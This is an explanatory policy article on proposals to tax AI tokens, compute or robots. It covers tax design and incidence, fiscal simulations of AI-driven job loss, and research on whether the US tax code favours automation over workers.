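# Taxing AI tokens, compute or robots to pay for automation: arguments, mechanisms and objections

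## What would be taxed, and how?

An automation tax is a government charge on machines or software because they do work that people would otherwise be paid to do. Different versions would tax robots, tokens (the small units of text that an AI model reads and writes), or compute (the chips, data centres and electricity that run the models). Supporters mostly want to spend the proceeds on people who lose their jobs, through retraining, public employment or cash payments. They also worry that taxes on wages, which now fund much of government spending, will raise less as machines take over more of the work.

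In 2017 Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, argued for taxing automation at about the time that EU lawmakers rejected a tax on robot owners (World Economic Forum, 2017). *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) traces how scholars then shifted their attention from factory robots to AI models. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. As of May 2026, nobody had formally introduced an AI tax in the US Congress, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). On 6 August three House Democrats introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026), which would tax token usage.

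### Tokens, compute and robots

When someone types a question into a chatbot, the software splits it into tokens, each a word or part of one. The model reads these and writes its reply one token at a time. Running a trained model to answer a request is called inference. Training is the earlier stage, in which a developer has the model learn from huge amounts of text. OpenAI trained GPT-3, an early model, on about 240 billion tokens, which Faivre and Cen equate to a few million books.

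A compute tax could fall on the chips in data centres, usually graphics processing units (GPUs), or on the electricity they draw. Developers need these chips both to train models and to answer users' queries (inference), so such a tax can reach both activities. A tax on the tokens that customers buy reaches only inference.

A tax on robots would need a definition of a robot, and borderline cases are hard to classify. A warehouse robot that carries shelves of goods to a human packer is a familiar example, but a sorting belt with cameras does some of the same work. It is also unclear whether twenty small carts run by one program are one robot or twenty. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a US policy group, asked Bloomberg Government "What counts as one robot?" and doubted that anyone could define one token either.

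### Four decisions

Whoever drafts such a tax has to decide what to count, whether to charge per unit or as a percentage of the price, who sends in the money, and whether to cover businesses, consumers or both. Most proposals are excise taxes, which apply to one kind of good or service. A familiar example is the petrol tax, which a discussion published by Marquette University (2025) uses to show how governments tax to steer behaviour as well as raise money.

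Firms will try to reduce whatever the tax counts. Faivre and Cen work this through for data centres. Taxing the electricity a centre uses gives its operator a reason to use less. Taxing the grid capacity it reserves gives the operator a reason to make demand steadier, which may be more useful to neighbours whose bills pay for new power lines. Electricity use is easy to measure because utilities already meter it, but a meter cannot separate the electricity used for AI from the rest of a building's use.

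Tokens have the opposite fault. They are specific to AI, and providers already count them to bill large customers, as Representative Greg Casar of Texas, the lead sponsor of the House bill, notes in his case for a tax, *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (2026). But the provider also decides how to divide text into tokens, so one that switched to larger tokens would report fewer of them, and owe less tax, for the same answer. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises this objection to token taxes in general. Casar would measure computing power as well as tokens, which closes one route to avoidance but adds a second thing to audit.

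The choice between a fixed charge per token and a percentage of the price matters a lot when prices change quickly. The investor Mark Cuban proposed a charge of less than 50 cents per million tokens, according to Digital Today, which would add less than a twentieth of a cent to a chatbot exchange of 1,000 tokens. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, prefer a percentage of the provider's bill. With a 10% tax, a provider that charges $1 for tokens would owe the government 10 cents.

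If a model costs $10 per million tokens, Cuban's charge, at its upper limit of 50 cents, adds 5%. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* cites an estimate that prices per token have been falling about two-hundredfold a year. On that trend, the same million tokens would cost 5 cents a year later, and the 50-cent charge would be ten times their price. A percentage tax avoids this because it shrinks with the price, but its revenue holds up only if use grows as fast as prices fall. It also raises nothing from a free chatbot, which has no price to tax. The sponsors of the House bill try to solve both problems by taxing either the value of tokens or the company's AI revenue, whichever yields more (Osmonbekov 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*).

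A government could collect the tax from the company that sells access to the model, the business that builds a product on it, the owner of the data centre, or the employer that installs a robot. Tax authorities generally like to collect from a few large firms, and most token proposals name the AI provider. The firm that sends in the money may not be the one that ends up poorer, though. Economists call the final distribution of the burden the tax's incidence.

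If a provider that owes 10 cents on a $1 sale raises its price to $1.10 and keeps its customers, they bear the whole tax. If it holds the price at $1, its owners bear it. A customer that is itself a business can pass the extra cost on through higher prices or lower wages, or accept a lower profit. Providers will find it harder to raise prices for customers who can switch to a good untaxed model. Casar wants to put the tax "on AI providers, not consumers", but a statute has much less control over who bears a tax than over who files it. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group in Washington, told Bloomberg Government that consumers would ultimately bear an AI excise.

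The last decision is whose use to tax, and supporters of a token tax disagree about it. A law firm that pays a model to check contracts is buying a business input, something it uses to produce a service for sale. A parent who asks the same model to plan a birthday party is a final consumer. The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood would tax the parent and exempt the firm. In *The future of tax policy* (2026), they argue that a tax on business inputs discourages investment and cascades, because each firm in a supply chain passes the tax to the next through its prices. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, took the opposite position. His campaign told Bloomberg Government that his token tax would apply to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers". Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator, also wants to tax commercial uses, according to Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence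 becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026).

Steyer and McMorrow focus on companies, where the layoffs happen, while Korinek and Lockwood look for revenue that does the least damage to production. An exemption that is central to one side's design would therefore defeat the purpose of the tax for the other.

### The range of proposals

Tokens, chips and robots are only some of the things that could be taxed. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for local, state and federal governments in the United States. Asad Ramzanali, who directs AI and technology policy at the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, recommends no single option. The options fall into six groups.

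| Group | Options | Who pays | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre taxes | 10 | Operators, owners, investors, cloud providers | Electricity tax, water fee, cloud computing tax |
| Chip taxes | 2 | Data centre operators, chip importers and exporters | Computer equipment tax, tariff or export fee on AI chips |
| Data taxes | 3 | Model makers, platforms, data brokers | Data tax, data broker tax |
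| AI company and product taxes | 10 | AI companies and enterprise users | Token tax, AI revenue tax, robotaxi tax, public ownership |
| Automation taxes | 4 | Employers | Robot tax, layoff tax |
| General tax reforms | 5 | Businesses, investors, wealthy individuals, heirs | Value-added tax, higher corporate income tax |

"Who pays" in the table means who would send in the money; who would ultimately bear the cost is uncertain. Only one of the 34 options is a token tax. A dozen fall on data centres and chips, and several of those, such as the water fee and an emissions tax, respond to neighbours' complaints and have little to do with lost jobs. The five general reforms would not single out AI. One reason people have proposed so many new taxes is that some of the best-known AI firms currently owe no tax on profits. According to Ramzanali, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income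 tax because they are not profitable. They would still owe a tax on tokens or revenue.

Voters generally support taxing AI, though their answers depend on which other policies they are offered. Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports another poll in which 69% of working-class voters backed taxing large companies that replace workers with AI. That was still the least popular policy tested, well behind free training for displaced workers at 84%. The largest survey, CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026), tested 79 policies on respondents who first read short arguments for and against each. Of these, 61 had more support than opposition, but tax measures did worse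 than job and training programmes. A tax seems to be more popular when people can see the money coming back to them. In Verasight's *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026), a June survey of 1,000 people who could choose several ideas, the most popular was a tax on AI companies and data centres paid out as a dividend to all Americans, at 39.9%.

### Three aims that conflict

Proponents want to tax automation to replace revenue that governments would lose if wages shrank, to remove a bias in the tax system towards machines, and to slow displacement so that workers have time to adjust. These three reasons recur in nearly every argument about jobs. Faivre and Cen also list covering the cost of regulating AI, and the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP) adds acquiring a public stake in AI companies.

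Gates has made the argument about bias most plainly. He wrote in August 2026 that an employer who hires a person pays payroll tax on the wages, while one who buys a robot can usually write off the cost at once, so "the tax system nudges you toward replacing people with machines" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). In 2017 he also argued for slowing automation. Casar's proposal combines all three aims. He would use the tax to pay for a public jobs programme modelled on the New Deal's Works Progress Administration, to put workers and machines on a more equal footing, and to delay layoffs. He answers the complaint that a tax would hold back AI adoption by calling this effect "a feature as much as a bug".

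A tax raises money only on activity that continues. Tracy Gordon and Elena Spatoulas Patel of the Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that slowing AI and raising revenue "pull in opposite directions". Suppose companies spend $100 billion a year on AI, and each percentage point of tax makes them cut that spending by $1 billion. A 10% tax then raises $9 billion and leaves $90 billion of spending. A 50% tax raises $25 billion and halves the spending. A 90% tax also raises $9 billion, but from a tenth of the original spending, and a 100% tax ends the spending and raises nothing. In general, revenue is the rate multiplied by the base, R = t × B(t), and it stops growing when a 1% increase in the rate (from 50% to 50.5%, for example) shrinks the base by 1%.

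A policymaker who wanted only to raise money would choose a tax base that barely shrinks when taxed. Gordon and Patel mention a tax on true windfall profits, which would leave the underlying investment intact, though they add that such windfalls are hard to capture. That tax would not save jobs. If the only aim were to delay automation, the policymaker would set a high rate on business use and accept that, if the tax worked, it would raise little money for the jobs programme.

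A third aim is to remove a tax bias that favors machines over workers. Once both carry the same tax, any further increase on machines would favor workers. The government could also close the gap by cutting payroll taxes, which would reduce its revenue.

A moderate tax can do a little of everything, and how much of each depends on how strongly firms react to price. The rates proposed so far are at the low end. The House bill would start at 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, with higher rates if unemployment rises. If prices fall two-hundredfold a year, a 3% tax passed on in full would delay any given price by about two days. If they fall tenfold a year, the delay would be less than five days.

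That makes such rates unlikely to delay layoffs much. It also weakens the objection from Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, who told Roll Call that if you tax AI "you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". A 3% levy would slow AI only slightly, though it might still affect where companies build. Delaying job losses for months would require a rate many times higher, and each increase would drive away more of the activity whose tax revenue was meant to fund support for displaced workers.

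## Would automation shrink tax revenue?

People who want a new tax to replace lost revenue assume that governments will collect less when machines take over paid work. Korinek and Lockwood estimate from 2023 data that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour. They count payroll taxes, which fund Social Security and Medicare and bring in about 36% of the total. The individual income tax brings in another 49%, and they count roughly four fifths of it, leaving out the fifth that comes from business and investment income. The part they count includes tax on pensions, which retired people will keep paying whatever happens to jobs, so the share directly at risk is somewhat below three quarters.

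In the European Union, labour taxes made up 51.2% of all tax revenue in 2023, consumption taxes 26.9% and capital taxes 21.9%, according to the European Commission's *Data on Taxation Trends*. The American figure is higher partly because it leaves out state and local taxes, many of which fall on sales and property.

European governments would nonetheless lose more with each job. According to the Tax Foundation's *The Tax Burden on Labor in Europe*, income tax and social contributions in 2024 made up 47.9% of the full cost of employing a single person on average pay in Germany, 47.2% in France, 41.5% in Sweden and 29.2% in the United Kingdom. Britain can tax work more lightly because VAT and council tax, a local levy on homes, bring in a larger share of its revenue, Alex Mengden of the Tax Foundation told Euronews (2026). Many rich countries are relying more on taxes on wages. Between 2023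 and 2024, social security contributions rose as a share of GDP in 26 of the 36 countries for which the OECD (2025) had data.

### What happens when one worker is replaced

Suppose a US company replaces an unmarried office worker earning $60,000 a year with AI software that costs $20,000. The worker and the employer each paid $4,590 a year in payroll tax, and the worker owed about $5,000 in federal income tax, so the federal government loses about $14,200 a year in these taxes.

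The government gets some of this back from the company, which used to spend $64,590 on the worker and now makes about $44,600 more profit. Corporate tax at 21% takes $9,400. The rest belongs to shareholders, who pay tax on dividends and on gains when they sell. *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) assumes an effective rate of 9% on capital gains, because owners can put off selling and their heirs can escape tax on earlier gains. At that rate, the government collects another $3,200. It recovers $12,500 in total, which leaves it $1,700 short before counting any tax on the $20,000 that the software company receives.

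This is close to the best case. Dynan and colleagues use an average tax rate of 15% on the income that AI brings to capital owners, after allowing for light taxation of new investment and some evasion. At that rate, the government recovers only $6,700. It may also have to pay the worker unemployment insurance, which generally replaces about half the old wage for 26 weeks, up to a cap that varies by state. In this example, that could be as much as $15,000, more than a year of the lost tax.

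The long-run effect on tax revenue depends mostly on whether the worker finds another job. On a new salary of $40,000, the worker and the new employer would pay about $8,700 in federal taxes. Together with the $6,700 from capital, that is more than the government collected before the automation. If the worker never finds another job, the loss recurs every year.

European governments would have to collect a larger share of the extra profit to break even. If software again cost 31% as much as the worker, the share would be almost 70% in Germany and about 42% in Britain, compared with 32% for the American worker, a figure that counts only federal taxes.

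Automation also changes who pays consumption taxes. The worker spends less and pays less VAT or sales tax, while shareholders spend more, though richer households tend to save more of their income. If competition forces the company to cut its prices, there is little extra profit to tax. Shoppers will spend some of the savings on other things that governments tax, so Ieong, Saputra and colleagues go too far in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base* when they argue that these gains escape tax altogether. Their point about profits earned abroad is harder to answer. If a French company replaces staff with an American AI service, much of the money that France used to tax as wages becomes American income.

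### A ceiling on labour taxes

A government could respond by raising tax rates on people who still have jobs. Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, calculate how much revenue this could raise. They assume that output is Y = A × K^a × L^(1−a), where K is capital, L is labour and A is productivity. In a competitive market, capital owners then receive a share a of output and workers receive 1−a, so a tax on wages at rate t raises t(1−a)Y.

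Higher rates also discourage work. Korinek and Lockwood assume that labour shrinks in proportion to (1−t)^e, so that if e is 0.5, a 1% cut in the share of pay that workers keep reduces total work by about 0.5%. Output depends on labour with the exponent 1−a, so it shrinks in proportion to (1−t)^(e(1−a)). Revenue is therefore proportional to t × (1−t)^(e(1−a)). Setting its derivative to zero gives the rate that raises the most money, t = 1/(1+e(1−a)). Multiplying that rate by the workers' share gives the ceiling on labour tax revenue as a share of output:

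(1−a) / (1+e(1−a))

With e = 0.5, the results are:

| Capital's share of income (a) | Workers' share | Tax rate that raises the most | Most that labour taxes can raise, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 77% | 46% |
| 0.7 | 30% | 87% | 26% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 95% | 10% |

The first row is close to the United States today, where federal, state and local taxes together raise about 25% of GDP, well below the 46% ceiling. In the second row, a government would need to tax wages at close to 87% to raise the same amount from them alone. In the third, no tax rate on wages would raise that much.

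The ceilings depend much less on the value of e than on the workers' share, which the formula takes as given. In the proof, e measures how much total labour supply responds to the share of pay that workers keep, with capital and the consumption tax held constant. Earlier in the paper, e stands for the Frisch elasticity, which measures how hours respond to pay when people feel no richer or poorer. People usually respond less than that to a lasting tax rise. Lowering e to 1/3 would lift the first ceiling to 50% but barely change the last one. The formula also expresses revenue as a share of GDP. As Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge, workers' total earnings could rise even as their share fell if AI made the economy several times larger.

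### What the simulations find

Most simulations of the US budget find that AI would improve it, though by less than the extra growth suggests. *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) estimates that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity would cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. It also estimates that five side effects of AI could cancel more than half of this gain: longer lives, fewer people in work, a shift from wages to more lightly taxed capital income, higher interest rates and an arms race. In the paper's disruptive scenarios, about 6 million fewer people would be working by 2036, according to *AI's $2.2 trillion deficit fix is already half fake, economists say* (Bove, 2026).

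The Budget Lab at Yale, a research centre that models US policy, has produced two sets of estimates. In the first, AI raises productivity growth to 2.5% a year for five years, from 1.8% over the past decade. Federal debt reaches 118% of GDP in 2035 without AI and about 100% with AI and full employment, according to Axios' *What an AI productivity surge would mean for the fiscal outlook* (2026). If many people leave the labour force and receive $5,500 a year each, debt reaches 108%, and if they receive $42,000 each, 112%. The loss of workers and the smaller payment together add about 8 percentage points to the debt, while raising the payment to $42,000 adds another 4. In the second set, the economy grows by 3.3% a year while labour's share of income falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is $216 billion higher as a result, but the projected deficit that year is $2.2 trillion, as Axios' *Don't count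 on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports.

Dynan and colleagues look furthest ahead, adding four AI scenarios to the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projection that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP in 2026 to 175% in 2056.

| Scenario | Extra productivity growth per year | Fall in number of workers | Who gets the extra income | Debt in 2056, compared with the projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
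| Gains shared | 0.5 points | None | Everyone, in proportion | 39 points of GDP lower |
| Rising inequality | 0.5 points | None | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Jobs lost, new jobs emerge | 0.5 points | 2% | Richest fifth | 49 points lower |
| Capital wins | 1 point | 6% | Capital owners in the richest fifth | 49 points lower |

Debt falls further in the second scenario than in the first because the richest fifth pay an average federal tax rate of 25.9%, against 20.6% for all households. Gordon and Patel write that debt falls most when AI displaces workers and the gains go to the top. The table only weakly supports that reading. The last scenario has twice the productivity growth of the second and third but ends with the same debt, because the extra income goes to capital and the government taxes it at 15%. If it taxed that income at 25.9%, debt would be 94 points lower. As Gordon and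 Patel also say, the size of the improvement depends heavily on how the government taxes capital.

The budget would probably be worse off than the last two scenarios show. Dynan and colleagues assume that other workers or new machines make up for all the work lost, and they do not estimate the cost of supporting people without jobs. In the "capital wins" scenario, they also ignore the tax lost when displaced workers' wages turn into profits, the loss that worries supporters of an automation tax. They argue that this loss might be small if those workers were poorly paid, since such workers pay little income tax. The loss would be larger if AI replaced accountants and programmers.

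Other models project worse fiscal outcomes. A contributor to the Washington Examiner finds that faster growth would raise interest and health spending by more than it raised tax revenue. Outside the United States, Ieong and colleagues simulate an average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Over ten years, its revenue is roughly flat in the best of six scenarios and falls 15% in the worst. The loss reaches 28% once they include support for displaced workers.

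### Evidence on jobs so far

Large-scale job losses had not appeared in the national statistics by early 2026. In *When Taxing AI, Don't Reinvent the Wheel*, Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation cites an unemployment rate of 4.4% and labour force participation of 83.7% among people of prime working age, both better than in most of the 2010s. He also cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found that the mix of jobs was changing in much the way it did when personal computers arrived. Hiring for entry-level office jobs had slowed, but he thinks the case that AI is the main cause is weak.

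Others put more weight on that slowdown. Reason (2026), a libertarian magazine, reports that mass layoffs of mid-career professionals have not happened but that openings for younger workers are starting to shrink in some industries. Korinek and Lockwood wrote in January that disappointing job data might be related to AI, but that this was not yet clear. National unemployment figures are a poor measure of the slowdown, because a company that stops recruiting graduates lays nobody off, and a graduate who takes a worse job elsewhere still counts as employed. The government would collect less tax from that graduate for years.

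In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Forecasting Research Institute survey that ran from October 2025 to February 2026, economists expected US growth, productivity and labor force participation to stay close to their historical trends until 2030. They gave exceptionally rapid AI progress a 14% chance. AI has advanced quickly since the survey, so that estimate may already be out of date.

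Dynan and colleagues cite a study by Feigenbaum and Gross of American telephone operators replaced by mechanical switches. Ten years later, the operators tended to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working. Employment in the towns hit hardest by Chinese imports in the 2000s eventually recovered, but almost entirely because new people, rather than the displaced workers, took the jobs. The new workers pay tax too, so this is still a recovery for tax revenue, but it came years after the losses.

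### When growth makes up the loss

A common reply is that a richer economy produces more tax revenue without any new law. ITIF, a Washington think tank that promotes technology, calculates in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* (2026) that workers' share of income would have to fall from 57% to 52% in a single year for federal revenue to drop below its starting level of $4.7 trillion. For revenue to be below that level after ten years, the share would have to fall to 21%. Workers' share has stayed mostly between 57% and 64% since the 1950s.

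This is a very low bar. ITIF's results imply that nominal GDP grows by about 4.5% a year, roughly the US average. At the ten-year threshold, the government would still collect $4.7 trillion, but prices would be higher and nominal GDP would be more than 50% larger, so revenue would have fallen from 17% of GDP to about 11%. But ITIF is too pessimistic in assuming that the government collects no extra tax from the capital owners who receive what workers lose.

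A fairer test includes both. Suppose the government takes 30% of wages and 15% of capital income. When workers receive 57% of income, it collects 23.6% of GDP. If their share falls to 47%, it collects 22.1%, and the economy has to be 7% larger to bring in the same amount. If their share falls to 27%, the economy has to be 24% larger. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close the 7% gap in less than four years, but governments already count on that growth to pay for existing commitments. If AI added half a percentage point to annual growth, the extra growth would take about 13 years to close it. The reply therefore holds if the shift away from wages is slow, but a quick shift would leave a shortfall for many years.

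The growth also has to exceed what budget projections already include. Muresianu, who expects AI to help the budget if it raises productivity, notes that CBO assumes productivity growth of 1.5% to 1.7% a year. AI might only deliver that growth, which would leave the deficit as projected.

Even when the growth is new, the budget benefits mostly because spending grows more slowly than GDP. In the shared-gains scenario, this accounts for 30 points of the 39-point fall in debt, while extra revenue accounts for only 2. Social Security, for example, raises retirees' pensions in line with prices, so they fall behind when wages rise faster. Dynan and colleagues doubt that politicians would let such gaps widen for 30 years, because Congress has kept revenue and much of its spending roughly stable relative to GDP for decades. If it kept doing so, faster growth would leave little spare money to support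 people who had lost their jobs.

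## Do current taxes favour machines over workers?

Supporters of an automation tax also argue that current taxes make people too expensive to employ, so firms buy machines that would not be cheaper without those taxes. This argument would apply even if growth made up for the lost revenue.

### A firm with $100,000 to spend

Suppose a US firm could hire an employee, pay for an AI subscription or buy a robot, and would spend $100,000 on any of them. The employee is single, has no other income and earns about $92,900, because the employer's share of payroll tax comes out of the same budget. The main federal taxes would be:

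| | Employee | AI subscription | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's payroll tax | $7,100 | None | None |
| Employee's payroll tax | $7,100 | None | None |
| Employee's income tax | $11,600 | None | None |
| Left for the worker or the seller | $74,200 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Deduction from the firm's taxable profit | $100,000, as it pays | $100,000, as it pays | $100,000, in the year of purchase |
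| Corporate tax saved at 21% | $21,000 | $21,000 | $21,000 |
| Firm's cost after tax | $79,000 | $79,000 | $79,000 |

The firm saves $21,000 in tax whichever it chooses, because wages are deductible just as software and equipment are. A write-off for robots therefore does not by itself favour them over workers. The difference is the $25,800 of tax on the worker's pay, more than half of which is payroll tax.

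The table overstates the gap somewhat. The AI provider and the robot maker pay their own staff out of the $100,000, and those staff owe payroll and income tax too. Payroll tax also entitles the worker to a pension and health insurance in old age, so part of it resembles compulsory saving. The Social Security share, 12.4 of the 15.3 percentage points, applies only to earnings up to an annual limit ($128,400 in 2018). A firm that replaces a lawyer on $300,000 therefore avoids less payroll tax, as a share of salary, than one that replaces a cashier.

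The table leaves out the benefit of deducting the robot's whole price in the first year, known as expensing, even though the robot will last for years. Under the ordinary schedule for a machine with a ten-year tax life, the firm would deduct 10% of the price in the first year, 18% in the second, 14.4% in the third and the rest by the eleventh. At an interest rate of 5%, those deductions would be worth about $17,600 today, compared with $21,000 under expensing. Expensing therefore saves the firm about $3,400, roughly a quarter of the $14,200 in payroll tax on the employee.

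Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel (2026), in *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI*, give expensing more weight. They compare a $500,000 machine with an employee who earns $500,000 over ten years, and point out that the firm can deduct the machine immediately but the wages only over the decade. But the firm also pays the wages over the decade. If it buys the machine with cash, it deducts each dollar in the year it spends it, as it does with wages. The machine has a tax advantage when the firm borrows, which Wamhoff and colleagues think is more likely for a machine than for a salary. The firm then deducts the full price long before it has repaid the loan, and also deducts the interest.

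Expensing also removes corporate tax from the normal return on a machine, which is the profit needed to make the investment worthwhile. Suppose the normal return is 5%, and the $100,000 robot brings in $105,000 after a year and then wears out. With expensing, the firm puts up $79,000 after its tax saving and keeps $82,950 after tax, which is still a 5% return. If it could deduct the price only when the robot wore out, it would owe 21% of the $5,000 profit and earn 3.95%. The worker, by contrast, still loses a quarter of what the firm spends on labour to tax.

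### How large is the bias?

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) measured the gap for the whole US economy in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* For labour, they added the 15.3% payroll tax to the average income tax of about 10% paid by people below the top 5% of earners, then adjusted for untaxed benefits such as health insurance. This gave an effective rate of 25.5%, almost the same as in the example. Counting the public benefits that people lose when they find work raises the rate to 33.5%.

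For machines, the paper estimates how much tax reduces the return on a new investment. It averages separate estimates for equipment, software and buildings, for different kinds of business, and for purchases funded by borrowing and by shareholders. The rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. Faster write-offs caused about half of the decline up to the 2010s. The rate is so low partly because many shareholders owe little or no tax. American households and the non-profit organisations that serve them directly held only 37% of corporate shares in 2018, down from 58% in 1981, and the paper treats the rest as free of further tax.

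The labour rate is a share of everything the firm pays for the worker, whereas the capital rate is a share of only the machine's net return. That return is usually much smaller than the machine's depreciation. With the paper's figures for equipment (a return of a little over 4% a year and depreciation of about 14%), a 10% tax on the return adds only about 2% to the yearly cost of using the machine.

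A gap like this can lead firms to automate work that a person could do at a lower cost to society. In the example, the firm pays $100,000 for someone who takes home $74,200. If a machine could do the job for $95,000, the firm would save $5,000 by buying it, even though the worker might have accepted anything above $74,200. Acemoglu and his co-authors call this "so-so automation", because it displaces a worker and adds little to productivity. The Tax Foundation illustrates their argument with self-checkout machines in grocery shops, but objects that the argument ignores the useful work cashiers can do after leaving the till.

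Acemoglu and colleagues estimated how much excess automation there is using a model in which firms give each task to a person or a machine, whichever costs less after tax. They looked for the tax rates that would raise the same revenue as current taxes with the least damage. The result depends mainly on how strongly people respond to tax. They assumed that if people could keep 1% more of their income, they would supply 0.7% more labour or 0.65% more capital. They also assumed that there are already too few jobs, because the typical worker who loses a job suffers a lasting 15% fall in earnings.

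On those assumptions, the best tax rates are 26.7% on capital and 18.2% on labour, whereas labour is currently taxed more than capital. Adopting these rates would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1%, raise employment by 4.02% and increase workers' share of income from 56.0% to 56.8%. People would be better off by the equivalent of 0.38% of their consumption. This gain is small relative to the rise in employment because the automation that the reform prevents was nearly worthwhile.

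Economists discussing the paper at the Brookings Institution questioned its assumption about capital. Eric Zwick said most economists think the supply of capital responds more strongly to tax than the supply of labour does, and cited estimates between 6 and 14, at least nine times the paper's figure. Robert Hall suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax on capital would be around 10%, about where it already was. Lawrence Katz added that investors can move money abroad. Acemoglu replied that individual firms may find capital easy to obtain even when total saving barely changes, and that the best studies put the response at around 0.7. When he and his co-authors assumed that capital markets work as badly as labour markets, the gains fell by about half. The direction of the bias therefore seems better established than its size. ITIF (2020) rejects even the direction, and argues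 that Acemoglu and his co-authors' proposal to raise taxes on machinery would reduce wage growth.

Tax law has since moved further in favour of machines. The paper's main estimates use the 10% rate from before the 2017 law, which let firms deduct the full price of most equipment bought between 2018 and 2022. Congress made full expensing permanent in 2025, so the 5% rate probably better reflects the present. In the model, the fall from 10% to 5% increased the range of automated tasks by less than 1%. It also raised employment by about half a percent, because cheaper machines make the economy larger, but each extra job cost the government about $170,000 in lost revenue.

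Zwick doubted that expensing had reduced the tax on machines that much. Expensing only brings deductions forward, so a firm that claims more now will claim less and pay more tax later. Tax receipts from a single period don't include those later payments. He also pointed out that claiming a deduction early is worth little when interest rates are low. Rates have risen since he wrote in 2020, which makes expensing more valuable.

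### Tax the machine or cut the tax on work?

The case for closing the gap with a new tax is known as the neutrality argument. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, and Bret Bogenschneider, a tax scholar, made it in their 2018 article *Should Robots Pay Taxes?* In a follow-up, *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, Bogenschneider argues that people are cheaper than machines for at least some work, so tax can determine which one a firm chooses. Somers, in *The case for taxing robots — or not*, reports a debate at MIT in which Abbott said governments could "level the playing field" by ending the tax advantages of machines or creating new ones for people. He suggested higher taxes on very profitable companies that rely heavily on automation. His opponent, Ryan Avent of The Economist, agreed that taxes should shift from labour to capital but did not want to discourage new technology.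 Avent won the audience vote.

Gates revived the argument in his August 2026 essay by comparing payroll tax with the robot write-off. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who rejected most of Gates's other proposals in GeekWire, said he would sign the robot tax "tomorrow" for the same reason. OnLabor, a labour law blog, applies the comparison to AI subscriptions. A company pays for tokens much as it pays a wage and can deduct the cost, but it owes no payroll tax on it. Executives at the investment firm Bridgewater Associates have called for a token tax on these grounds.

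A neutral tax would add about 17% to the AI provider's price, so that $100,000 of AI spending included $14,200 in tax, the same as the payroll tax on the employee. The House bill starts at 2% of token value, so it would close only a small part of the gap. A higher rate would be harder to justify on grounds of neutrality, because some of the provider's price already covers payroll tax on its own staff.

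Gates would accept a tax that goes beyond neutrality. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, quotes him as saying that a richer society can afford "a little inefficiency as the price for keeping people employed". He thinks critics overlook the value of work to people and communities, and he wants to spare uses of AI that make medicine and education cheaper. This argument for favouring workers needs a different defence from the claim that the tax system is tilted against them. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, attacked Gates's earlier proposal on this point, calling it "protectionism against progress".

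Other critics accept that the gap exists but would close it by changing the taxes that cause it. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* recommends higher taxes on capital in general, because a tax on robots alone would need a definition of a robot and would fall more heavily on some industries than others. In 2020, Acemoglu himself said that if an automation tax proved impractical, the government should cut payroll tax and reduce the subsidy to capital. His paper strongly supports cutting payroll tax. It compares the capital tax cuts the United States made between 2000 and the mid-2010s with other reforms that would have cost the government the same amount. In 2000, the rates were 20% on capital and 25.5% on labour.

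| Reform | Tax on capital | Tax on labour | Change in employment | Cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | 10% | 25.5% | +1.0% | $163,000 |
| Cut only labour taxes | 20% | 21.1% | +3.6% | $46,000 |
| Cut capital taxes but add an 11.4% automation tax | 8.6% | 25.5% | +2.4% | $67,000 |
| Cut labour taxes and raise capital taxes | 26.7% | 18.2% | +5.1% | $32,000 |

In the model, an automation tax does better than simply making machines cheaper, but worse than a tax cut for workers. It becomes useful when governments cannot change the other rates enough. With the tax rates of the 2010s fixed, a tax of about 10% on newly automated tasks would raise employment by 1.14% and reduce output by 0.10%. The firm with the $95,000 machine would then keep its employee, because the machine would save it only 5% before the tax. But a government would have to identify the machines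 that replace people in tasks that people still do fairly well, and both Katz and Zwick doubted that tax officials could. Zwick predicted that the tax would create plenty of work for accountants, since consultants are already paid to relabel parts of buildings as equipment to qualify for faster write-offs.

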